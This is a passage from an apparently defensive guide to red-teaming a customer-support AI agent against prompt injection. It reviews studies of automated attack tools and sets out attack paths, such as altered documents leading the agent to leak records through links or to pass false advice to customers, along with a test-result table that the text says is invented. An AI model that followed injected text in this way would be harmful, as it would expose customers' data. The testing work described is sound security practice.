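| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 1,671 | 1,783 | 6 | 8 |

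*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, Help Net Security, November 20, 2026) reports that in three of the four comparisons, the model trained on more attacks was easier to hijack. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because only one gap is large and the others are one or two tasks. The two attack collections for Llama were also almost the same size. Each comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't show that training made either one worse than before. Zorz notes that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen model.

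He and colleagues have better evidence that the tools repeated the same techniques. They used a language model to describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then grouped similar descriptions into techniques. Another model scored, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's also stopped improving early. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so rephrasing an attack the tool had already found could count as variety.

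The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward for techniques it hasn't used before. Its score on Qwen reached about 0.60. Against three models trained with PIPETTE, adaptive attackers with about 250 attempts per task succeeded on no more than 10% of the 40 tasks. PIPETTE also changes how the defending model is trained, so the variety of attacks may not explain all of the improvement.

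Training on attacks can also make an agent less useful. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut Llama's completion of ordinary tasks from 40.2% to 15.5%. With PIPETTE, Qwen's completion rate rose slightly, from 61.9% to 64.9%.

The support company should therefore group its test attacks by entry point, target and the technique used to influence the model, and report results for each group. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 0.3%. But if those attempts are rewordings of ten techniques, and the wording makes no difference, up to about 26% of similar techniques might still work.

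### A release decision for the support agent

The company can now list its results alongside the paths it mapped at the beginning. The results below are invented. The figure of 500 tickets a day assumes, as before, that the agent reads the altered document for 5% of tickets.

| Path to customer data | Control that closes it | Test result | Largest loss if the model is fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's ticket → another customer's record → reply | Credential that works only for the signed-in customer | 5,000 scripted requests; no other customer's record returned | The attacker's own record |
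| Attacker's ticket or altered document → web request from the company's servers | No tool for opening links; proxy with approved destinations | 300 scripted attempts; all refused | None through this path |
| Altered document → honest customer's record → link or image in the reply | Plain text; code that rejects web addresses written by the model | One form of web address got through | One record per affected ticket, up to 500 a day |
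| One customer's details → case note → reply to another customer | Reader list saved with each note | 200 pairs of tickets; every reply blocked | None through this path, but staff must review blocked replies |
| Altered document → false advice → customer gives details to a fraudster | Only named employees can edit the documents; no code can check the advice | Outsiders could edit nothing; scripted false advice reached the customer | Whatever up to 500 customers a day hand over |

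Developers can't release the agent until they fix the code that let the web address through and the script finds no other gaps. False advice is harder to deal with, because restricting who can edit documents doesn't help if an attacker takes over an employee's account.

The company can avoid that risk at first by releasing the agent only for questions about delivery dates. Answering those requires the customer's order but not the internal documents, so the company can leave document search off. It can add other kinds of ticket after testing them.

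It should agree on what would block a release before it runs the tests, when nobody yet has a reason to lower the standard. For this agent, any of the following should be enough:

- the script gets protected data out, or gets another customer's record into the prompt;
- a path to more than one customer's record depends only on a detector or the model's own resistance;
- a possible loss remains that no senior manager has accepted in writing;
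- the alarms don't stop the agent, or the logs can't show what a test leak took;
- staff can't keep up with the tickets that the agent passes to them.

A few successful attacks on the model needn't block the release. At the invented rate of four successes in 600 attacks, ten hostile tickets a day would lead the model to follow hostile text about once every 15 days. The company can accept that if each success exposes only the attacker's own record.

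### What should trigger a retest

The table shows which tests to repeat after each kind of change.

| Change | Scripted test | Attacks on the real model | Ordinary tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version, or a different fallback model | No | Yes | Yes |
| New or updated provider classifier | No | Yes | Yes |
| New standing instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| New tool, or wider permissions for an existing one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
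| New data source, or new people who can edit an existing one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New approved outbound address | Yes | No | No |
| Suspected leak | Yes | Yes | If the repair changes the agent's work |

A new model should be tested against the full set of attacks even if it is more capable than the old one, because *INFUSE* found that greater capability did not by itself make models more resistant.

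The company could run a small fixed set of attacks and harmless tickets every week to detect changes that the provider doesn't announce. A sudden change in the results would be a reason to ask the provider what happened and repeat the full tests. The company should keep this set private and put new attack techniques in a separate set, so that the weekly results stay comparable.

### Questions to put to the provider in writing

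The Frontier Model Forum says model developers can work with other companies in the supply chain to support downstream safeguards, so a company deploying an agent has good reason to expect its provider to answer questions about protections. If the provider doesn't answer, the company should assume the protection it asked about is absent and base its release decision on that.

1. Which protections against prompt injection run on the exact model, interface and cloud platform we use, and which do we have to switch on?
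2. Do you scan results from our own tools, or only from tools that you run?
3. When you detect an injection, do you block the content, warn the model or ask the user, and do we receive an alert that we can log?
4. What are the attack success rates for this model when it calls tools, with your safeguards on and off? Please give them per attempt and per scenario, and say whether the attackers adapted and how many distinct techniques they used.
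5. What is your classifier's false positive rate on ordinary business messages?
6. Can a different model answer some of our requests, and will you tell us when it does?
7. Can we stay on a fixed model version, and how much notice will you give before you change the model or its safeguards?
8. May we attack our own deployment, and can you turn off your classifier for a test account?
9. Which logs will you give us for tools that run on your servers, including every outside address they contact?
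10. What do you store from our customers' messages, for how long, and which other companies receive it?
11. How quickly will you tell us about a breach or a flaw that affects our agent, given that we may have only 72 hours to notify a regulator?
12. Which of these answers will you include in our contract, and what liability do you accept if a protection you promised was not running?
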